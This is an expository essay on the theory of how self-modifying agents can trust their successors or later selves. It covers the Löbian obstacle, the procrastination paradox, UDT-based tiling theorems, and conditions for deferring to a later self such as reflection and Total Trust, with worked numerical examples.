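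We can conclude from outside that the line is safe for good, but none of the agents can prove it. Each can prove only that the line is safe for κ steps, and it's unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed this. A successor also can't adopt stronger axioms than its parent's, however good its reasons. In the abstract that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* reproduces, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write that their methods leave the underlying puzzles "only partially addressed". The formal details also matter, because one of Fallenstein's reports on MIRI's list concerns a version in which mathematical strength decreases after all.

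### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong if a new logic removes the obstacle carelessly. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the same choice to an identical agent the next day.

Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent that trusts its successor would reason. If today's agent doesn't press the button, tomorrow's agent will either press it or have found an argument that someone will press it later. Either way, someone presses the button, so today's agent doesn't have to. Every later agent reasons the same way.

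The table compares this agent with one that starts at level 7 of the countdown. Both have an adviser that always recommends waiting, and both press the button if they can't justify waiting.

| Day | Agent that accepts all its successor's proofs | Agent that starts at level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits, relying on day 2 | Waits at level 7, relying on level 6 |
| 2 | Waits, relying on day 3 | Waits at level 6, relying on level 5 |
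| 7 | Waits, relying on day 8 | Waits at level 1, relying on level 0 |
| 8 | Waits, relying on day 9 | Presses the button, because level 0 has nothing to rely on |
| 1,000 | Waits, relying on day 1,001 | The button was pressed long ago |

Every agent in the middle column has a proof that someone will press the button. Each proof depends on the next one, and all of them are wrong because no agent ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button on the first day. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox.

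We can use the paradox to test the other proposals. The line of agents that believe ZF is inconsistent fails. Each agent accepts the next one's proofs, so each can prove that someone will press the button, but nobody does. Their systems are consistent but still prove false statements. Fallenstein's sound sequence avoids the problem because its agents don't accept each other's proofs of sentences like "sooner or later, someone presses the button." Parametric polymorphism avoids it too. Any theorem that doesn't mention κ is true, so no agent can prove that someone will press the button in a line where nobody does, and an agent of this kind has to press the button itself.

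A builder can recover some of the lost flexibility by setting a deadline. A computer can check whether someone pressed the button by day 100, so the agents in Fallenstein's sequence can pass that goal along. The agent on day 100 can't rely on a successor to press the button, so it presses the button itself.

The paradox also bears on whether this work matters for agents that don't run on formal proofs. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* guessed that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that one has to start somewhere, and that a precise model lets people state exactly what it can't do. He compared this to chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who doesn't know even that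 is confused about the game.

I find the button more persuasive than the chess comparison.

 

The reasoning about the button requires only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, and doesn't use axioms or proof codes. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities, is subject to almost the same paradox.

### Changing what counts as a licence to act

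The machine with the assistant seems to need only a small change. Its designers could let it act on "T proves A" as well as on A itself. Weaver agrees that this solves the problem with the assistant. It also works for a machine that has a short proof that A is provable, when the proof of A itself would be astronomically long.

The repair doesn't fix two other cases. In one, the machine proves "either A is true or T proves A". Either half would permit the action, but the machine can't determine which half holds, so it isn't permitted to act.

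In the other, A is a general statement, "B(*n*) holds for every *n*", and the machine has proved that T proves B(*n*) for each *n*, but it still can't conclude A. No consistent system that includes arithmetic always permits this step. Let B(*n*) be "*n* is not the code number of a proof in T that 0 = 1". T can prove that every one of these statements is provable in T. If *n* is not the code number of such a proof, T can show this by a mechanical check, and if it is, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including B(*n*). If T permitted the step, it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

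Weaver proposes that the machine should act on statements that are assertible, meaning they have a perfect rational justification. His rules allow a step from A to "A is assertible", and from "each B(*n*) is assertible" to "it is assertible that B(*n*) holds for every *n*". The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. So if either A is true or the system proves A, then A is assertible.

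The system gives up the step from "A is assertible" back to A. It also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, so the machine can't assume that a sentence is either assertible or not. Both would cause problems with a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first rule and also not assertible, so L is false. If assertible sentences were always true, L would therefore not be assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so L would be true as well.

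Weaver shows that, if his starting axioms are true, the system is still safe to act on, in the sense that it never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, never proves that such a sentence is assertible, never proves that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. As with parametric polymorphism, this reassurance is available to the designers but not to the machine.

With an endless line of successors, a familiar problem returns: a parent can't vouch for a successor that follows the same rule for acting. Suppose a successor acts once it has proved that an action is assertibly safe. Its parent can conclude only that it is assertible that the action is assertibly safe, and the rules provide no way to remove the extra layer. A parent that may act on up to seven layers can therefore vouch for a successor that may act on up to six. All the agents keep the same logic, which is better than the countdown,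 but the number of layers allowed still falls with each successor. If agents may instead act on any number of layers, the parent learns that some number is enough for each of its successor's actions, but it doesn't learn a particular number that would justify its own action.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, approaches the problem from the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. He lists what the proof of Löb's theorem needs:

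- sentences that refer to themselves
- the rule that an agent who knows "if A then B" and knows A also knows B
- the rule that an agent knows every theorem
- introspection, the principle that an agent who knows A knows that it knows A

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, satisfies the last three and adds the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Once self-reference is allowed, it follows that the agent knows everything, including that 0 = 1. The standard logic of belief, KD45, has a weaker axiom instead, that an agent never believes a contradiction, but it fails too. The agent believes this axiom about itself, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", since the condition never holds. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

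Ahrenbach argues against banning self-reference because people reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents will too. He is also unwilling to give up the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. He proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. A logic that keeps self-reference, this principle and the two ordinary rules cannot also include introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it.

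That may be reasonable to accept about people, who often don't know what they know. But if an agent's knowledge consists of proofs in a fixed system, introspection (line 4 of the proof above) holds because anyone can check a proof mechanically. A builder who wants to use a logic without introspection needs some other account of what the agent's knowledge is.

### Proving that a proof will exist

The post *Working through a small tiling result* keeps ordinary logic and changes what the agent has to prove. A program is either offered chocolate or shown another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want it to take the chocolate and to accept many kinds of successor, but every program in every resulting line of successors must take the chocolate too.

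The natural definition is that a program is good if every program in every line of accepted successors starting with it takes the chocolate. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts any successor it can prove good is itself good if its proofs are correct. But it can't prove that it is good, so it won't accept a copy of itself. To prove itself good, it would have to prove that every program it can prove good is good. In particular, it would have to prove that if it can prove a chocolate-refusing program good, then that program is good. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove the refusing program good.

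The post changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the successors for which it can find such a proof. It meets both conditions by construction, so it can prove itself good and accept a copy of itself. It also accepts the first program and everything that the first program accepted.

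According to the post, someone suggested the underlying idea 13 years earlier. The first program's problem, in the post's account, was that it needed one proof of fixed length to justify trusting all later proofs, however long. The second program proves only that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof about it.

A commenter worried that the new definition refers to itself and so might have many solutions, in which case the program might trust exact copies but not slight variants. The commenter then withdrew the objection. By Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

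The program gives up a direct guarantee about its line of successors. The new definition requires that this program takes the chocolate and that a proof exists about the next one. Concluding that the next one takes the chocolate requires believing the proof. We can do that for every successor if we trust the proof system, but the program can't. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts a program after proving that a proof of its goodness exists. The post calls the method brittle and notes that it doesn't enable the program to trust its own theory.

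The method also depends on what the agents are supposed to do. Each program has to take the chocolate itself, so there is something to check for each one. For the button, a single press by anyone is enough, so the matching definition would call an agent good if it presses the button *or* if there is a proof that its successor is good. An agent that never presses and always appoints a copy of itself is then good exactly when there is a proof that it is good. T therefore proves "if T proves this agent good, it is good", and by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent is good. The same holds for every copy in the line, even though none of them ever presses the button.

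## Testing trust based on expected value

An agent that reasons with probabilities can rely on its successor without being certain that the successor is right. It can estimate the expected value of leaving the successor alone and of changing it, then choose the option with the higher value. It doesn't have to accept that everything its successor proves is true, a requirement that the agents that acted only on proofs could not meet.

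Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The probabilistic version would replace "T proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 90%", so an agent that can prove "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ is true" could also prove φ. This fails when φ is "0 = 1". A sensible agent knows that it gives "0 ≠ 1" a probability very close to 1 and that the two probabilities add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives "0 = 1" less than 90%. Because it can prove that the condition is false, it can prove the "if" statement, but it can't prove that 0 = 1.

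Löb's argument fails for a probabilistic agent at the step where T proves that it has proved something, because that step requires exact knowledge of one's own beliefs. A probabilistic agent knows its beliefs only approximately. If it assigns a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it can be almost sure that the probability it assigns is more than 89.999%. It can make this margin as small as it likes, but not zero.

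This removed an objection, but it didn't show that any particular agent would trust its successor. A computer also couldn't run the probabilistic logic that Armstrong examined, which Christiano and colleagues had developed. According to the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version and had worked through the case of a self-modifying agent that used it. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, addresses whether agents would trust their successors. It proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that maximize expected utility do not want to change their later selves.

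### Wanting to bind one's later self

In these theorems, an agent lacks trust in its later self only if it strictly prefers modifying that self to leaving it alone. An indifferent agent still counts as trusting, though it might make the modification.

Many agents with sensible beliefs fail this test. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, Omega, who predicts you perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and the expected value of being someone who refuses is $0. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that follows either standard decision theory (causal or evidential) therefore refuses, but before the flip it would pay up to $45 to be modified so that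 it had to pay. An agent that follows UDT pays without being forced, because it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before the flip.

Some philosophers see no conflict here. They say that refusing is the best action and paying is the best policy, and that these answer different questions. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski replies that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so a theory of agents can't treat each decision separately. Whoever is right about the word "rational", separating the two questions doesn't help with delegation, because the earlier self would still pay to stop the later one from refusing.

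Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 and revised it in 2010. To state the two versions, let π be a policy and *o* an observation. Observations include the agent's memories, so an agent that has learned for thirty years is the same agent facing a different observation. The policy the agent actually follows is π\*, the actions available at *o* are *Aₒ*, and utility is *u*. The expected value E*ₚ* uses the agent's prior *p*, its beliefs before it observed anything.

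UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A_o} E_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\bigr).$$

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} E_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\bigr).$$

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, then green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4. UDT 1.0 therefore presses red in both rounds and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four complete policies and presses green in both rounds.

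### Two theorems that assume too much

Any theorem of this kind must assume that the world is fair, because an unfair world could punish agents just for staying the same. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Demski and colleagues make this precise with Policy Fairness, the assumption that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. For example, a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron. It could also pretend to solder, convincingly enough to fool any observer, and later choose to do whatever the new circuits would have made it do. Under Policy Fairness, both policies have the same expected utility.

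Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is one with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. The two have the same expected value, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the policy with self-modification. But UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation, so it leaves no decisions for which it would need to trust its later self.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it comes up, but it might want to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1 to avoid mistakes like the one in the button example. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The button example violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy ($10 against $5), but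 pressing green looks worse in each round ($2 against $4).

To prove this by contradiction, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred to modify itself at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the policy with the same outward behavior and no self-modification is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the action this policy recommends at that observation must look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

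Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and the proof doesn't cover how the agent reaches those decisions.

Fairness also limits all three of their theorems. A robot that solders in a faster processor can't get the same results by pretending to solder. The theorems therefore cover an agent's wish to change what its later self would choose, but not its wish to make its later self more capable, even though that wish is a large part of why an embedded agent delegates.

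### Trusting the rule without knowing the choice

Theorem 3 is also about UDT 1.0, but here the agent has to reason about how its later self will decide. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, at some other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it, on the supposition that the agent was going to give the forced response anyway.
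- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Take the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent supposes only that its second response will be the one from the best pair, whatever that is, it must expect at least as much as the best pair is worth.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own at the second observation is also the one from the best pair.
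- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

Here is an example. In the morning, a robot in a greenhouse can open the vents, or it can solder the response "water the plants" into its circuits for the evening. It can also pretend to solder. These are its estimates for each pair of ordinary actions:

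| Morning | Water in the evening | Don't water |
|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | 60 | 80 |
| Pretend to solder | 50 | 70 |

The proof starts with the value of really soldering and shows that it can't exceed the value of the best ordinary morning action.

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then watering, which is 50. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is at most the value of the best morning action followed by watering, which is 60.
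3. That is at most the value of the best pair, which is 80.
4. That is at most what the robot expects from the best morning action if its evening response is "whatever the best pair contains". This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That equals what it expects if its evening response is "whatever UDT 1.0 selects". This is Action Coordination.
6. That equals what it expects from the best morning action with no supposition about the evening at all, because the robot is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

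Write *m* for soldering, *m̂* for pretending, *b* for the forced response, *J* for the evening response from the best pair, and *K* for the one UDT 1.0 selects. If E(*x*, *y*) is the expected utility of doing *x* in the morning and *y* in the evening, the whole proof is

$$E(m) = E(\hat m, b) \le \max_a E(a, b) \le \max_{a,\,a'} E(a, a') \le \max_a E(a, J) = \max_a E(a, K) = \max_a E(a).$$

The argument would be the same if the robot soldered in "don't water", which is the right response. The first value would be 70 instead of 50, and the robot would still have no reason to prefer soldering.

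A reader can see from the table that the robot won't water the plants, but the robot never uses that fact in its reasoning. If it had a billion possible evening responses, it might have no idea which one it would give, and the six steps would still be valid. Demski and colleagues call the result Vingean because the robot doesn't need to predict its later self's response. It trusts its later self because it knows the rule that self will follow.

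The proof does require the robot to know a lot about itself. Its estimate for *J* includes a statement about its own estimates, so it has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the logic by Christiano and colleagues for this, but accept that the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because that logic can't be computed in practice.

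### What happens when the later self grows

Faith in Joint Argmax requires that the agent never underestimate the value of its future choice. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), an earlier attempt at a theorem, describes an agent whose estimates violate a similar condition. A causal reasoner plays matching pennies against a powerful predictor. It keeps losing, and each time it calculates that the other side of the coin would have won. It may come to think that heads and tails each have a 50% chance of winning while "whatever I choose" has almost none, so it would be glad to have somebody else fix its choice.

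A more capable later self doesn't make the assumption easier to meet. Suppose again that each option is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that the agent's estimate is the average value of the best option. That estimate is too low about 61% of the time with 9 options and about 63% of the time with 99. The maximum shortfall does shrink, from 10 points with 9 options to 1 point with 99.

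Even this depends on values having a ceiling. Suppose values can be arbitrarily high but become half as common with every 7 points or so. The best of 9 options is then worth about 28 on average and the best of 99 about 52, but the typical error (the standard deviation) stays at 12 or 13 points however many options there are. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows for a shortfall, but its proof assumes utility lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover this case.

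An agent can always satisfy the assumption by being overconfident. If it expects 1,000 points from a later self that will get only 40, Faith in Joint Argmax holds and the agent sees no reason to change itself. All the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs. The theorem shows that an agent with suitable beliefs won't modify itself, but showing that those beliefs are accurate takes a separate argument.

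#### Changing more than one response

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in these theorems, because the agent's memories are part of what it observes. Editing its code or replacing itself with a new program does count. Such changes rarely affect only one response. If an agent with 20 yes-or-no sensors edits its code to ignore one of them, it can change its response in 524,288 situations.

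Evaluating a large change as many small ones can give the wrong answer. In a three-round version of the coloured-buttons example, pressing green every time earns $10, pressing red every time earns $5, and any mixture earns nothing. An agent that is nearly sure it will press red in every round would lose money by switching one or two responses to green, but switching all three would double its money. Action Coordination compares responses only in pairs, and in any pair red looks best as long as the remaining press will almost certainly be red. Theorem 3 doesn't cover switching all three, because Limited Self-Modification excludes it.

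Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be relaxed a good deal, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it will have observed only some of the consequences. This is true whether the change affects infinitely many responses directly or starts an infinite chain of further modifications.

Suppose an agent considers two changes. The first affects only how it sorts tomorrow's mail, so the agent can test it and repeat the experiment a hundred times. The second makes it discard a certain kind of message forever. After 10,000 good days, the record fits "this is harmless" and "this is harmless until day 10,001" equally well. The agent might have other reasons to prefer the first hypothesis, such as knowing what the messages contain, but no amount of waiting will settle the question.

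The agent could adopt the change for a one-year trial and then decide whether to renew it. This would replace one permanent decision with a series of temporary ones, but the modified agent would make every decision after the first. If the change affected how the agent judges results, the agent would be using that altered judgment to evaluate the change.

Trust in a permanent successor is still possible despite this limit, but it has to come partly from understanding how the successor works, because a record of good behavior can't be enough. A theory of delegation for an agent that never stops changing would have to supply that understanding at every stage.

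#### Keeping the same prior

UDT evaluates every response with the beliefs the agent started with, but the agent can still learn. In a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes an updateless agent's learning as reacting to new information the way its past self would want it to.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely, and you see some practice flips first. In Version A, when the coin lands tails, Omega considers what you would have done on heads *after seeing those same practice flips*. You should pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight practice flips, the probability of heads is 9/10, so you pay, but after ten in ten it is 11/12, so you refuse. An ordinary learner would estimate the coin's bias the same way.

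In Version B, Omega averages over everything you might have seen in practice, and your chance of getting the $100 equals the overall chance that you would pay. So you should pay even after ten heads in a row. An agent using UDT takes the practice flips into account exactly when Omega does.

So an agent with a fixed prior can use evidence that the prior already accounts for. Results of the agent's own thinking are harder. In the earlier safe example, the code is hidden in the product of two huge numbers. If the agent's multiplier is reliable according to its prior, an agent following UDT can use the answer much as it would use a practice flip in Version A, and it opens the safe. But an agent that has hardly begun to think might have a prior on which the multiplier's answer has nothing to do with the code. Thirty years later, the agent fully understands multiplication, but under UDT it must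 still choose as though all 10,000 codes were equally likely.

Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because its early beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything. They would like UDT to act as if it had updated on its own reasoning whenever that would help. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when only the agent's thinking has changed. Attempted solutions start from logical inductors, whose beliefs about mathematics improve over time.

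Another difficulty is that the later self may face situations the prior never contained. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, while an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. If an agent's prior has no concept of a virus, it can't supply an expected value for any of the later self's responses to one. The formula requires that value, so the theory breaks down in the strict sense.

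Demski has since described the need for a prior as a "real cost" of UDT. In *Coherent Care*, he notes that causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs and options. The need for a prior is a minor drawback for an agent that already has one, as most Bayesian models do, but it seems a major one when two agents don't share the same concepts, as with a human and an AI. He mentions a possible solution in which the agent carries its prior along with its current beliefs, so that both can change.

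### When any action might disrupt the agent

*Communication & Trust* (2025) is the follow-up in which any action might disrupt the agent's computation. It began at a conference where Demski presented the earlier theorems. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he started over several times.

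Communication might help. Suppose the agent in the two-round version of the button game can leave itself a note of which button it pressed. If the second self finds a "green" note, it gets $10 for pressing green and nothing for pressing red, so it presses green. If it finds a "red" note, it presses red and gets $5. The first self can work this out, so it presses green. UDT 1.0 now does as well as UDT 1.1, without either self having to choose the whole policy or assume that coordination problems don't exist.

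If every action carries a chance of disruption, the agent's trust in its later self affects even decisions that have no obvious connection to self-modification. Trust is then a matter of how much the agent expects to gain or lose from disruption. Suppose the greenhouse robot can save time, worth 1 point, by climbing a wobbly ladder, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will fall and damage its memory. If it expects 80 points from its later self when intact and 30 when damaged, the risk lowers its expected score by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 points, so it should climb. A robot that expected better results from a damaged later self would count the same risk as a benefit.

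The chance of disruption also makes an unlimited future harder to deal with. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of disrupting the agent, independently of the others, and the agent acts once a second. After 30 days, the chance of at least one disruption is about 93%. Knowledge of Decision Procedure required the agent to be certain that its later self would still be following the original rule, but an agent that runs for years can't base its trust on that assumption.

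## Testing trust in a future self that keeps learning

An agent that keeps learning will later believe things it doesn't believe now. It can make a decision today, using its present beliefs, or leave the decision to its later self. In the tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues, everything the later self learns is an observation that the original prior already allowed for. Trusting the later self is easy to justify for that kind of learning, but an agent that learns for years will also learn in other ways.

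### A later self that has only gathered evidence

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and nobody has looked at it. You can take a bet that wins you $10 on heads and loses you $10 on tails, or refuse it. If you decide now, both options are worth $0 on average.

Tomorrow your later self will see the result of a free test that is right 80% of the time. If the test points to heads, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6, so your later self takes it. If the test points to tails, your later self refuses the bet and gets $0. The two results are equally likely, so leaving the decision to your later self is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = $3.

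The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent. Write *e* for the evidence, *a* for an action and *u* for utility. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E(u \mid a, e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,E(u \mid a, e).$$

The left side is the value of choosing an action after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing one now. The left side can't be smaller, because the later self could always take the action you would have taken today. The proof assumes that gathering the evidence takes no time or resources and that looking at it doesn't change what the actions are worth.

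A related condition concerns beliefs directly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called it reflection:

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = x\bigr) = x.$$

Under the reflection principle, if you learned that your later self will be 80% sure of heads, you should become 80% sure of heads now. Your belief today should therefore equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you think your later self is equally likely to be 80% or 20% sure of heads, your belief today should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent whose beliefs satisfy reflection will always be content to leave a decision to its later self.

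Now suppose that your later self reads the test backwards with probability *r*, without noticing. When it does, it takes the bet if the test points to tails, and so loses $6 on average. Leaving the decision to it is worth

$$3(1 - r) - 3r = 3 - 6r.$$

At *r* = 0.25 this is still $1.50, but once *r* exceeds one half you would do better to refuse the bet today.

An agent that expects this of itself can accept deals that together guarantee a loss. At *r* = 0.8, you expect your later self to lose $1.80 on the bet. A bookmaker offers, for $1, to take over your later self's result, keeping any winnings and covering any losses. You accept, because you expect to be 80 cents better off. The next day he offers the bet, and your later self takes or refuses it on its merits. Either way, the wins and losses cancel and you are $1 poorer. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can build such a trap if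 and only if an agent would rather make some decision itself than leave it to its later self.

### What the classical results take for granted

Good's theorem and reflection both assume a Bayesian agent that starts with a complete list of hypotheses. They also assume logical omniscience, so they don't cover a later self that has only thought longer about the same facts.

The agent must not forget anything either. Van Fraassen also proposed a generalized version of reflection, in which your present belief should lie between the lowest and highest of your possible later beliefs. Joseph Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* shows that this holds for agents with perfect memory who always know what time it is. It fails for ordinary forgetting. Suppose you are certain today that the spare key is under the third flowerpot. Knowing that in ten years you will have forgotten and will give it a 20%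 chance is no reason to doubt it now.

The hardest requirement for a long-lived learner to meet is having a complete list of hypotheses. An embedded agent is too small to hold one, and Demski and Garrabrant say this ruins a number of theoretical guarantees. The agent has to add hypotheses over time.

For decades, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's equations, and some looked for an unseen planet or dust cloud that might be pulling on Mercury. Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Suppose we ask an astronomer in 1880 how likely general relativity is, given that astronomers in 1920 will be 95% sure of it. She can't answer, because she can't state the theory. Reflection fails here just as UDT did for the agent whose prior had no concept of a virus.

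*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same case to show a second difficulty. Mercury's orbit is widely accepted as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. But a Bayesian learns everything she can from an observation as soon as she makes it. The orbit was already known by 1915, so updating on it again would change nothing.

She could set aside some probability for ideas nobody has had yet. Say she gives the unseen planet 60%, the dust 35% and "something else" 5%. Years of searching then turn up no planet. To update, she needs to know how likely that result was under each hypothesis. She can estimate this for the planet, but "something else" makes no predictions, so any figure she uses for it is a guess.

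Both astronomers can still understand many of the same questions, such as whether anyone will ever find a planet inside Mercury's orbit. The astronomer in 1880 could reasonably defer to the one in 1920 on that question without knowing what theories will appear in between. Good's theorem can't justify this deference, because the later astronomer won't have reached an opinion just by ruling out hypotheses the earlier one already had. The justification has to come from how astronomers arrive at new theories and test them.

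### Trusting a later self without agreeing with it

Reflection is also too strict for some later selves that clearly deserve trust. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it isn't certain what its own opinions are. An "expert" here can be anything you might defer to, including your later self. Modesty is normal for an embedded agent, which has to learn about its own beliefs much as it learns about anything else.

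In one of their examples, there are two possibilities, *a* and *b*, and you give each 50%. If *a* is true, the expert gives *a* 90%. If *b* is true, the expert gives *b* 80%. So if you learned that the expert was 90% sure of *a*, you would know that *a* was true and raise your own probability to 100%. Under Reflection, you would stop at 90%. The expert stays at 90% because it can't tell exactly how sure it is, so it can't draw the same conclusion. You would still want this expert to decide for you, because it is closer to the truth than you are in both cases.

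Philosophers' most popular repair of reflection for modest experts is to adopt the opinions the expert *would* have if someone told it what its opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this principle is too weak. Suppose the expert always gives 80% probability to whichever of *a* and *b* is false. If you told it its own opinions, it would work out the truth, so the principle allows you to defer to it. But if you let it decide whether to take a bet that wins $10 if *a* is true and loses $10 if *b* is true, it would take the bet exactly when the bet loses.

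They propose instead that you defer to an expert when, for any decision at all, you would rather have it made with the expert's opinions than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

$$E_{\text{now}}\bigl(X \mid E_{\text{later}}(X) \ge t\bigr) \ge t.$$

Under Total Trust, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t* too. This is weaker than Reflection, which requires you to match the expert's exact estimate. Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues prove this for one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a direct proof for all quantities together.

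The post *Local Trust* has a good example of the difference. A forecaster called Alice predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. You know the following about her:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

You start by giving rain a 40% probability. If you learn that Alice's forecast is at least 75%, your probability becomes 75%, so you trust her about rain. But if you learn that her forecast is exactly 75%, your probability becomes 70%, which violates reflection.

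A bet wins $27 if it rains and loses $73 if it doesn't. On your own you would refuse it and get $0. Alice takes it whenever her forecast is 75% or more. When she says 100%, which happens 1/15 of the time, the bet wins $27. When she says 75%, which happens 1/3 of the time, it rains only 70% of the time because she is slightly overconfident, so the bet loses 0.3 × 73 − 0.7 × 27 = $3 on average. Letting her decide is worth 27/15 − 3/3 = $0.80. Hearing her forecast and then deciding yourself is worth $1.80, because you would bet only when she says 100%. An earlier self usually can't do this with a later self, because it is no longer there to correct the forecast.

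Total Trust can still be a severe test. If the later self misreads its evidence with *r* = 0.25, then when it says it is 80% sure of heads, the chance of heads is really 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. You would let it decide on the even bet, but not on a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $7 on tails. At 80% it would take that bet, and lose an average of 50 cents each time. The limit of one half on *r* applied only to the even bet. Any *r* above zero violates Total Trust, because some bet will always look good at 80% and bad at the true figure.

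A later self that is too cautious easily passes the test of trust. If it gives heads a 60% probability whenever heads is certain and a 40% probability whenever tails is certain, you would gladly let it make any decision that depends on the coin.

Trust can also be limited to some subjects. You might trust a weather service about rain but not about share prices. Similarly, an agent might defer to its later self about physics but not about which results are worth having.

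Total Trust does not require exact agreement or perfect self-knowledge, but it keeps the other classical assumptions, since both sets of opinions are ordinary probabilities over one fixed list of possible worlds. To cover a later self that has thought for longer, we need a model of thinking.

### Beliefs as prices in a market

Garrabrant and colleagues provide such a model. A logical inductor is a process that assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as "the millionth digit of π is a 7", and revises them every day. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

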